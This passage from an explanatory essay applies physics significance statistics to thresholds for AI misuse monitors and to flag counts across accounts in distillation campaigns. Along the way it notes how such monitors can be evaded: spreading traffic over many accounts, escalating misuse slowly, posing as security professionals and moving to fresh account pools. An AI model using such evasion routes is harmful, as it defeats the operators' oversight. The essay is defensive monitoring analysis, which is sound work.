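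The peak is broad. Any threshold from 3.8 to 4.5 gives an AMS within about 4% of the maximum, but the catch rate falls from 9.7% to 2.3% over the same range. An operator with a reason to maximise significance could therefore choose 3.8 and catch twice as much misuse as at the peak, with almost no loss of significance.

Punzi makes a similar case against the simpler formula s/√b in *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*. The formula ranks an experiment that expects 0.1 signal events and 0.00001 background events above one that expects 10 signal events and 1 background event, although the first would usually see nothing. Maximising s/√b can also push the catch rate very low. For the invented monitor, it peaks at a threshold of 4.45, where the monitor catches only 2.6% of misuse.

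Punzi recommends maximising

catch rate / (a/2 + √b),

where a is the number of standard deviations needed to claim a discovery. The added a/2 stops the ratio from growing without limit as b approaches zero. With a = 5, the best threshold is 3.9. The monitor then catches 81 acts of misuse with about 480 false alarms, and its AMS is 3.59. Punzi's rule would catch nearly twice as much misuse as the AMS rule, but still less than half as much as the 0.05% limit.

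### When the false-positive rate is uncertain

The figures above apply when the operator knows exactly how many false alarms to expect. The next table uses the longer AMS formula, in which ρ is the relative error in that number. The comparisons of real monitors between data sets suggested an error of around 30%, even after a correction for the usual shift.

| Error in the expected false alarms (ρ) | AMS at the 0.05% limit | AMS at 4.20 | AMS at a probability of one half | Highest AMS, and its threshold | True and false flags at that threshold |
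|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.01 | 3.67 | 3.03 | 3.67 at 4.2 | 45 and 133 |
| 10% | 0.42 | 2.33 | 2.94 | 3.11 at 4.7 | 14 and 13 |
| 30% | 0.14 | 0.97 | 2.45 | 2.47 at 5.0 | 6 and 3 |
| 50% | 0.08 | 0.60 | 1.93 | 2.11 at 5.2 | 3 and 1 |

A 10% uncertainty in the expected number of false alarms lowers the AMS at the old threshold from 3.67 to 2.33. The 133 expected false alarms are then uncertain by 13, slightly more than their chance scatter of 12. Raising the threshold to 4.7 increases the AMS to 3.11, because so few false alarms remain that the 10% uncertainty has little effect. At each level of uncertainty in the table, moving the threshold recovers about half of the lost significance.

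The tradeoff for this recovery is more missed misuse. The catch rate falls from 4.5% to 1.4% when ρ is 10%, and to about 0.3% when ρ is 50%. Attackers are doing as much harm as before, but the rule lets more attacks through because the information about harmless traffic is worse.

At the 0.05% limit, an error of 10% is 500 false alarms, more than twice the number of true flags, and the AMS drops to 0.42. The monitor still flags the same 215 acts of misuse. The operator can no longer prove from the count that misuse is present, but can still block or investigate each flagged exchange.

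Flagging whenever misuse is more likely than not works well if ρ is unknown. It loses some significance when the false-positive rate is known exactly, but comes close to the best possible AMS when ρ is 10%, 30% or 50%. This is partly a coincidence of the numbers used here, since the rule's threshold moves with the misuse rate. Overestimating ρ also loses less significance than ignoring it. An operator who set the threshold at 5.0, the best for a ρ of 30%, would lose 21% of the significance if ρ were actually zero. One who ignored ρ and set the threshold at 4.2 would lose 61% if ρ were actually 30%.

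The choice of formula matters at these thresholds. In *Discovery sensitivity for a counting experiment with background uncertainty*, Cowan (2012) compared the longer AMS formula and the simple one, s/√(b + ρ²b²), with simulated experiments. The longer formula agreed well with the simulations, but the simple one severely overestimated the significance over important ranges of background and uncertainty. For the invented monitor with an error of 50%, the simple formula would put the best threshold at 5.3 and the significance there at 3.1, while the longer formula gives a significance of 2.1 at the same threshold.

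Even the longer formula slightly overstates significance when there are so few events. *Criteria for projected discovery and exclusion sensitivities of counting experiments* (Bhattiprolu, Martin and Wells, 2020) recommends calculating an exact p-value from the expected counts instead of using a large-sample approximation. With three or four true flags, one false flag and an error of 50%, this method gives a significance of about 1.9 instead of 2.1.

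A single week's result could also differ greatly from the expected one. At a threshold of 5.2, the monitor would raise an average of 4.5 flags a week, but in nearly one week in five it would raise two or fewer. Bhattiprolu and colleagues show that the median expected significance can fall when an experiment collects more data, because counts are whole numbers. An operator who scanned thresholds for the highest median could mistake a jump caused by whole-number counts for a real optimum.

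### When the misuse rate is uncertain

The threshold that maximizes s/√b also maximizes catch rate/√(false-positive rate), whatever the misuse rate. Physicists call the second ratio the significance-improvement characteristic, because it is the factor by which a selection multiplies the significance of the unselected data. For the invented monitor, its maximum is 12.3, at a threshold of 4.45.

The full AMS depends slightly on the misuse rate, because s is not always much smaller than b. The least-cost threshold depends on that rate much more. Throughout the table, one miss counts as much as 1,000 false alarms.

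| Misuse a week, out of 10 million exchanges | Best threshold for s/√b | Best threshold for AMS | Highest AMS | Least-cost threshold | Misuse caught at least cost | False alarms at least cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.45 | 4.40 | 0.39 | 3.09 | 28% | 9,900 |
| 1,000 | 4.45 | 4.20 | 3.67 | 2.17 | 63% | 149,600 |
| 10,000 | 4.45 | 3.76 | 30.6 | 1.25 | 89% | 1.06 million |

Suppose the operator sets the threshold at 4.20, expecting 1,000 acts of misuse a week. If there are only 100, the AMS at that threshold is within 1% of the best achievable, and if there are 10,000, it is about 7% below the best. Under the cost rule, the same errors in the expected number would make the total cost of misses and false alarms 2.3 times and 1.8 times the minimum, respectively.

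The result is unreliable even though the threshold is stable. With 100 acts of misuse a week, the expected AMS is only 0.39, and matching the 3.67 from the original example would take about 90 weeks of traffic. If the expected false alarms were also uncertain by 10%, the AMS at that threshold couldn't exceed about 0.5, however long the operator waited.

These comparisons assume that misuse becomes more or less common without changing in character. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) makes the same assumption, that examples within each class look the same as before, to prove how a classifier's probabilities should change with the base rate. A real increase in misuse could break this assumption. If attackers discover a method that produces low scores, both the misuse rate and the distribution of misuse scores will change, and even the peak of s/√b will move.

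### What the bell curves assume

The highest AMS occurs where the monitor flags only one harmless exchange in 75,000. Operators normally wouldn't have enough labelled examples to check that the bell curve holds that far from its centre. *Full-event anomaly detection for new physics searches at the Electron-Ion Collider* (2026) examines the significance improvement only at thresholds that at least 100 background events in the test set pass. An operator following this rule would need about 7.5 million labelled harmless exchanges for a threshold of 4.2 and 77 million for 4.7. The test that gave Iris an AUC of 0.962 had 750 harmless requests.

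The bell curves fit that test fairly well in the range it covers. At a false-positive rate of 2.0%, Iris caught 67.6% of the harmful requests, and the invented monitor would catch 67.2%. At 5.7%, Iris caught 78.7%, and the invented monitor would catch 82.2%. But thresholds of 4.2 or more depend on how often harmless exchanges score that high, and those exchanges are thousands of times rarer than the false positives in the test.

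A small group of unusual users could change the result. Suppose that one harmless exchange in 1,000 comes from security professionals, whose exchanges score 2 on average instead of 0. The AUC would fall by only 0.0003, but false alarms at strict thresholds would increase much more.

| Threshold | False alarms without the group | False alarms with the group | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.17 | 149,600 | 153,800 | 3% |
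| 3.29 | 5,000 | 5,980 | 20% |
| 4.20 | 133 | 272 | 104% |
| 4.70 | 13 | 48 | 267% |

At the threshold of 4.20, the professionals would add 139 false flags, three times the number of true ones. An operator who didn't know about them would see a large excess and could mistake it for misuse. Even at a threshold of 4.7, the 35 extra false flags would outnumber the 14 true ones. Because the relative error grows with the threshold here, a stricter threshold offers less protection than the table of uncertainties suggests.

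Real monitors do have groups of this kind. At the setting that Alfano and colleagues calibrated to flag 1% of harmless conversations in validation, Iris flagged 0.09% of harmless coding sessions and 2.0% of harmless cybersecurity requests. Those rates are based on only three flagged sessions and 15 flagged requests, but chance is very unlikely to explain such a large difference. A better monitor may reduce the problem. Anthropic's original *Constitutional Classifiers* paper found that larger classifiers generally had lower false-positive rates on chemistry questions at the same robustness to attacks.

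The shape of the misuse score distribution matters just as much. If misuse scores spread 1.4 times as widely as harmless scores, with a higher mean that keeps the AUC at 0.96, the highest AMS rises from 3.7 to about 20. It occurs at a threshold of around 5, where the monitor catches about 8% of misuse with two or three false alarms. A monitor with an AUC of 0.96 can therefore give either weak or overwhelming evidence.

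If the spread of the misuse scores is at least √2 (about 1.41) times that of the harmless scores, s/√b has no peak, because the catch rate falls so slowly at high thresholds that its ratio to the square root of the false-positive rate keeps growing. The AMS still has a peak, because the expected signal eventually becomes too small to provide any evidence.

This situation may be realistic. If both groups of scores follow bell curves, the catch rates at two false-positive rates are enough to estimate the ratio of the curves' widths. The results for Iris imply that misuse scores spread about 1.4 times as widely as harmless ones. For Kimi K3, a language model that Alfano and colleagues prompted to score the same requests, the ratio is about 2.2. These are rough estimates, since one of the rates for Kimi K3 depends on a single false flag. But the difference between the ratios explains how Kimi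 K3 could have a slightly lower AUC (0.948) than Iris, yet raise far fewer false alarms at the strict setting while catching 57.6% of the harmful requests.

An operator can avoid assuming a curve by ranking each new score among scores from known harmless traffic. Araz and Spannowsky (2026), in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches*, use this approach, known as conformal prediction, to turn the output of any anomaly detector into a significance. They warn that the usual large-sample formulas cannot detect errors in the model of the background. But with m harmless examples, the lowest possible p-value for a new exchange is 1/(m + 1), so reaching one in 75,000 takes about 75,000 examples. Those examples must also resemble current traffic, or the operator must know how to reweight them.

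### Leaving out the harm of a miss

Elwood and Krücker call the loss of signal events "tolerable" as long as what remains is pure enough. An operator might reasonably take the same view when investigating whether a new kind of misuse exists. With the threshold of 4.20, investigators would have about 178 exchanges to read in a week, and about 45 would be misuse. With the 0.05% limit, they would have more than 5,000, and only one in 24 would be misuse.

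Neither the significance rule nor a false-positive limit requires the operator to assign a value to harm, but in the example the false-positive limit catches nearly five times as much misuse.

The threshold of 4.20 is equivalent to counting a miss as only six times as bad as a false alarm. For different true losses from a miss, the next table compares the total loss from misses and false alarms at this threshold with the lowest total that the same monitor could achieve.

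| A miss is really as bad as | Extra cost with the highest-AMS threshold | Extra cost with the 0.05% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 false alarms | 0.4% | 33% |
| 100 false alarms | 16% | 2% |
| 1,000 false alarms | 84% | 52% |
| 10,000 false alarms | 352% | 272% |

The significance rule does nearly as well as the best threshold only when a miss is about 10 times as bad as a false alarm. The monitor is then hardly worth using to stop misuse, since even the best threshold reduces the total harm from misses and false alarms by only 3.5% compared with flagging nothing. When a miss is 1,000 times as bad, the best threshold reduces that harm by 48%, while the significance rule reduces it by 4%.

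Uncertainty about false alarms also matters much less under the cost rule. Suppose harmless exchanges with high scores are 30% more common than the operator thinks. At a likelihood ratio of 10, the monitor will raise about 45,000 more false alarms than planned. But correcting for this would only raise the threshold from 2.17 to 2.28 and lower the total cost by 1%. The same 30% error cuts the AMS at the significance-chosen threshold from 3.67 to 0.97.

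Some misses also do more harm than others. Elkan notes that approving a fraudulent card payment costs the bank the amount of the payment, so it can make sense to refuse a large payment that is probably legitimate. Similarly, a misuse monitor could use a lower threshold for requests about pathogens than for requests about spam, whereas the AMS counts every true flag equally.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calculates how much testing an AI model needs before release, based on how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose a regulator considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. A clean test result would then need at least 915 trials if the harm rate in question is 1%, and at least 92,097 if it is 0.01%. The requirement may therefore be impractical when harm is rare. Someone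 setting a monitor's threshold faces a similar problem, since treating misses as much worse than false alarms may produce more false alarms than reviewers can handle.

An operator could combine the approaches by maximising significance subject to a minimum catch rate, much as physicists relax a threshold that fails their other conditions. For the invented monitor, any minimum above 4.5% would determine the threshold by itself, because the AMS rises steadily as the threshold goes up to 4.20, where the catch rate is 4.5%. A minimum of 20%, for example, would put the threshold at 3.34, with about 4,200 false alarms a week.

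## Finding accounts with more flags than chance allows

The monitoring task closest to a physics search is deciding whether an account, or a group of accounts, has raised more flags than harmless use would produce. The operator acts on a count of flags, so a monitor too imprecise to justify blocking single messages might still identify accounts involved in misuse. This works only if the operator knows how many flags to expect from a harmless account.

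### How companies have found misuse across accounts

Several recent company reports concern distillation, or training one AI model on another's answers. The technique is standard, but AI companies forbid competitors from secretly using it on their models. A single message is weak evidence of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) quotes a request for expert data analysis that looks innocent until variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts. Anthropic attributed over 16 million exchanges, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese AI companies.

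Anthropic traced the campaigns in large part by linking accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure. The accounts it attributed to DeepSeek also shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes further campaigns. Its figures show how differently they spread their traffic.

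| Campaign, as attributed by Anthropic | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, over 10 days | almost 300,000 | 5,380 | 6 |
| Xiaomi, over 20 days | over 400,000 | over 1,500 | 13 |
| Zhipu, over 10 days | 770,609 | 273 | 280 |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | nearly 3 million | over 3,500 | 860 |

Six requests a day is unremarkable for one customer. The same report describes a network of dating apps that used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people. The instructions looked like ordinary role-play, and no single exchange revealed the deception or how the apps made money from it.

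OpenAI has found large groups too. Its *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* dates the first activity to early July 2026, and The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reports over 15,000 accounts. The Chinese news report *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (新智元, 2026) says OpenAI bans thousands and sometimes tens of thousands of coordinated accounts a week, whole networks at a time. Some investigations start outside the monitor. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one that began with AI-generated social media posts and led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts.

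Anthropic's two reports mention classifiers, metadata and "behavioral fingerprinting", but they don't give the number of flags or the significance level that leads to a ban. Showing what such a rule would do therefore requires an invented example.

### Eight flags instead of one

Suppose a service has a million harmless accounts that each send 200 messages a week, and its monitor has a false-positive rate of 0.5%. Each account then raises one false flag a week on average. If flags are independent, the number per account follows the Poisson distribution, the standard one for counts of rare events. With an average of b, the probability of exactly n flags is

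e^(−b) × bⁿ / n!.

For b = 1, the probability of eight or more flags is about 1 in 100,000, equivalent to 4.3 standard deviations. A rule that selects every account with at least eight flags would wrongly select about 10 of the million.

Suppose that 1% of the harmless accounts belong to security professionals, whose messages set off the monitor five times as often as other users' messages do. These professionals average five flags a week, and 13% of them will reach eight. The rule therefore picks out about 1,300 professionals as well as the 10 ordinary users. If the service also has 1,000 misusers who average 10 flags a week, the rule catches about 780 of them. Including the professionals lowers the share of selected accounts that belong to misusers from 99% to 37%.

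Waiting for more data makes this worse. Over four weeks, an ordinary account averages four flags and a professional's 20. A limit of 16 flags would wrongly pick out about five ordinary accounts and 8,400 of the 10,000 professionals. More data make it clearer that the professionals' accounts differ from the average, but that difference isn't evidence of misuse.

This spread between users is the systematic uncertainty of an account-level test. Across all the harmless accounts, the expected number of flags has a standard deviation equal to 38% of its average. Setting ρ to 38% in the longer AMS formula greatly underestimates the number of wrongly chosen accounts. It lowers the significance of eight flags from 4.3 to 3.7 standard deviations, which implies about 100 such accounts, but the real number is over 1,300. The estimate is too low because the formula applies a moderate error to every account,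 whereas here the error is zero for almost all accounts and very large for a few.

A higher limit would protect the professionals but miss more misusers. At 14 flags, the rule would wrongly pick out only about seven of the professionals, but a misuser who averages 10 flags a week would have a 14% chance of reaching the limit in a given week, down from 78%. Flags that come in bursts cause a similar problem. One harmless project on malware could set off the monitor eight times in an afternoon, and the Poisson formula would count those flags as eight independent events.

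### Measuring the background in a comparison sample

Gamma-ray astronomers have long had to estimate a background that varies from place to place. They point a detector at a suspected source and count N_on photons, then point it away from the source and count N_off. If α is the time spent on the source divided by the time spent off it, the expected background is αN_off and the excess is N_on − αN_off.

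Li and Ma (1983), in *Analysis Methods for Results in Gamma-Ray Astronomy*, found that experimenters often overstated the significance of such an excess. Some had allowed for chance scatter in only one of the two counts. Li and Ma instead tested whether a single background rate could explain both counts. Their formula for the significance is

S = √(2{N_on ln[((1 + α)/α) × N_on/(N_on + N_off)] + N_off ln[(1 + α) × N_off/(N_on + N_off)]}).

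They tested the formula on about 100,000 simulated observations for each setting. It gave the right probabilities as long as both counts were above about 10, for α anywhere between 0.1 and 10. With N_on = s + b and N_off = 1/ρ², it is identical to the longer AMS formula. The on/off method thus provides a measured background with a known statistical error, which the significance calculation lacks.

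For a monitor, "on" could be the suspected account and "off" a set of similar accounts over the same period. Suppose the monitor flags an account 30 times in four weeks, and the operator compares it with 10 others that each send as many messages, so α = 0.1.

| The 10 comparison accounts | Their flags | Expected for the suspect | Significance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 40 | 4 | 7.5 |
| Security professionals | 200 | 20 | 2.0 |
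| Five ordinary users and five misusers like the suspect | 170 | 17 | 2.7 |
| Ten misusers like the suspect | 300 | 30 | 0 |

If the suspect is a security professional, the first comparison is badly misleading and the second is fair. But the operator has to know which group the account belongs to, and someone misusing the system can claim to be a professional. Verified customers would make a safer comparison sample. Anthropic's September report argues that safe access to advanced biology will require "account and institutional signals" of who the user is, and operators could use the same information to define the groups.

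The last two rows show the danger of matching too closely. The accounts most similar to a suspect in timing, topic and wording may belong to the same campaign, in which case their flags raise the estimated background rate and hide the suspect's excess. Using traffic that the operator has already checked by hand would avoid this, but that traffic may be too old or too scarce to match current use.

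A monitor could also compare an account with its own past. This automatically allows for the owner's profession, and a sudden rise in flags could reveal a stolen account. But it can't reveal an account created for misuse, because the misuse is there from the first day. A misuser could also increase their misuse slowly, so that each month's flags raise the background for the next. The method has no protection against this kind of adaptation, because astronomers developed it for gamma-ray sources, which don't react to the choice of comparison region.

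### Searching a million accounts

Even if the operator knows the background rate exactly, the strength of the evidence from an excess of flags depends on how many accounts the operator searched. Eight flags would be strong evidence against an account chosen in advance for some other reason, but among a million accounts, about 10 will reach eight by chance. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect.

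For M separate searches, each with a probability p of a false alarm, Li and Ma calculate the chance of no false alarm at all as

(1 − p)^M.

If all the harmless accounts are alike, raising the limit from eight flags to 11 cuts the chance of any false alarm to 1%. It also lowers the weekly chance of catching a misuser who averages 10 flags from 78% to 42%. The higher limit would still pick out about 140 of the professionals, because the correction accounts only for chance. Li and Ma go too far in calling the result the probability that the source is real, because the probability that an account is guilty also depends on how many guilty accounts there are.

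Counting the searches is harder when they overlap. A physicist looking for a new particle of unknown mass scans a continuous range, and an excess at one mass partly shows up at neighbouring ones. Physicists correct for this with a trial factor, the probability of an excess that large anywhere in the range divided by its probability at a fixed mass. Simulating the whole search would give this factor, but for an excess of 5 standard deviations it would take about 10 million simulations.

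A shortcut by Gross and Vitells (2010), in *Trial factors for the look elsewhere effect in high energy physics*, needs about 100. Let q be the square of the significance at each mass. As the physicist moves along the range, q rises and falls. For its peak to exceed a level c, q must either start above c or climb through c at least once. High climbs are too rare to count, so Gross and Vitells count climbs through a low level, c₀, and use a known formula for how quickly they become rarer:

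P(peak above c) ≤ P(q above c at a fixed mass) + N₀ × e^(−(c − c₀)/2),

where N₀ is the average number of climbs through c₀ when there is only background. In their test, 100 simulations gave 4.34 climbs through a level of 0.5, and the formula closely matched about a million full simulations. For an excess of 5 standard deviations, c is 25 and the trial factor comes to about 37, which reduces the significance to about 4.25. The correction for the Higgs boson was larger. *The Look-Elsewhere Effect in Searches for New Physics* (2026) recounts how ATLAS's 5.9 standard deviations became 5.1 after a trial factor of roughly 100.

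An operator who checks every seven-day window in an account's history has the same problem of overlap. Neighbouring windows share most of their messages, so multiplying the p-value by the number of windows would overcorrect. The shortcut relies on approximations that need larger counts than one flag a week. Running the same search on simulated harmless accounts would be safer.

Unplanned choices are even harder to correct for. *Comment on "Accumulating Evidence for the Associate Production of a Neutral Scalar with Mass around 151 GeV"* (2021) re-examined a claimed particle whose proponents had used a trial factor of 5. It calculated a trial factor of about 12 and a significance of about 3.5, without correcting for tests and datasets that the proponents might have chosen after seeing the data. An operator makes the same kind of choice when they notice an odd account and then adjust the time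 window or the score threshold until it stands out.

Testing the chosen accounts again on the next week's messages avoids this problem. The 10 ordinary accounts with eight flags would almost certainly not reach eight again. But about 180 of the 1,300 professionals would, because their higher rate is not due to chance.

### Counting flags for a whole group

A misuser can stay below any per-account limit by opening more accounts. Moonshot's accounts averaged about 56 requests each over the 10 days. Suppose a monitor flagged 5% of those requests, 10 times its false-positive rate. The accounts would average fewer than three flags each, and only about 40 of the 5,380 would reach eight. Together, though, they would raise 15,000 flags, compared with 1,500 for the same amount of harmless traffic. That excess is far too large for a 30% error in the false-positive rate to explain.

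The operator has to identify the group without using the flags, because a group chosen for its many flags will show an excess even if every account in it is harmless. Grouping accounts by payment method or IP address avoids this problem, but the operator still has to account for the number of groups tested. If a million harmless accounts fall into 50,000 groups of 20, and each group averages 20 flags a week, two or three groups will reach 40 by chance.

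Real groups are also less random than that. Twenty accounts that share an office network may all belong to one security firm, which would average 100 flags a week. Differences between users partly average out in randomly formed groups but add up among colleagues. A mistake would also do more harm, because an operator that bans whole networks would shut out the entire firm.

One company may also see only part of a campaign. In September 2026, three US agencies warned about distillation aimed at Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* reports that the traffic went through the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers, resellers and gray-market proxies. Anthropic found one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation with unrelated customers' requests. This mixing dilutes the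 excess of flags even for an operator who has identified every account in the network. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool, where any count of flags would have had to start again.
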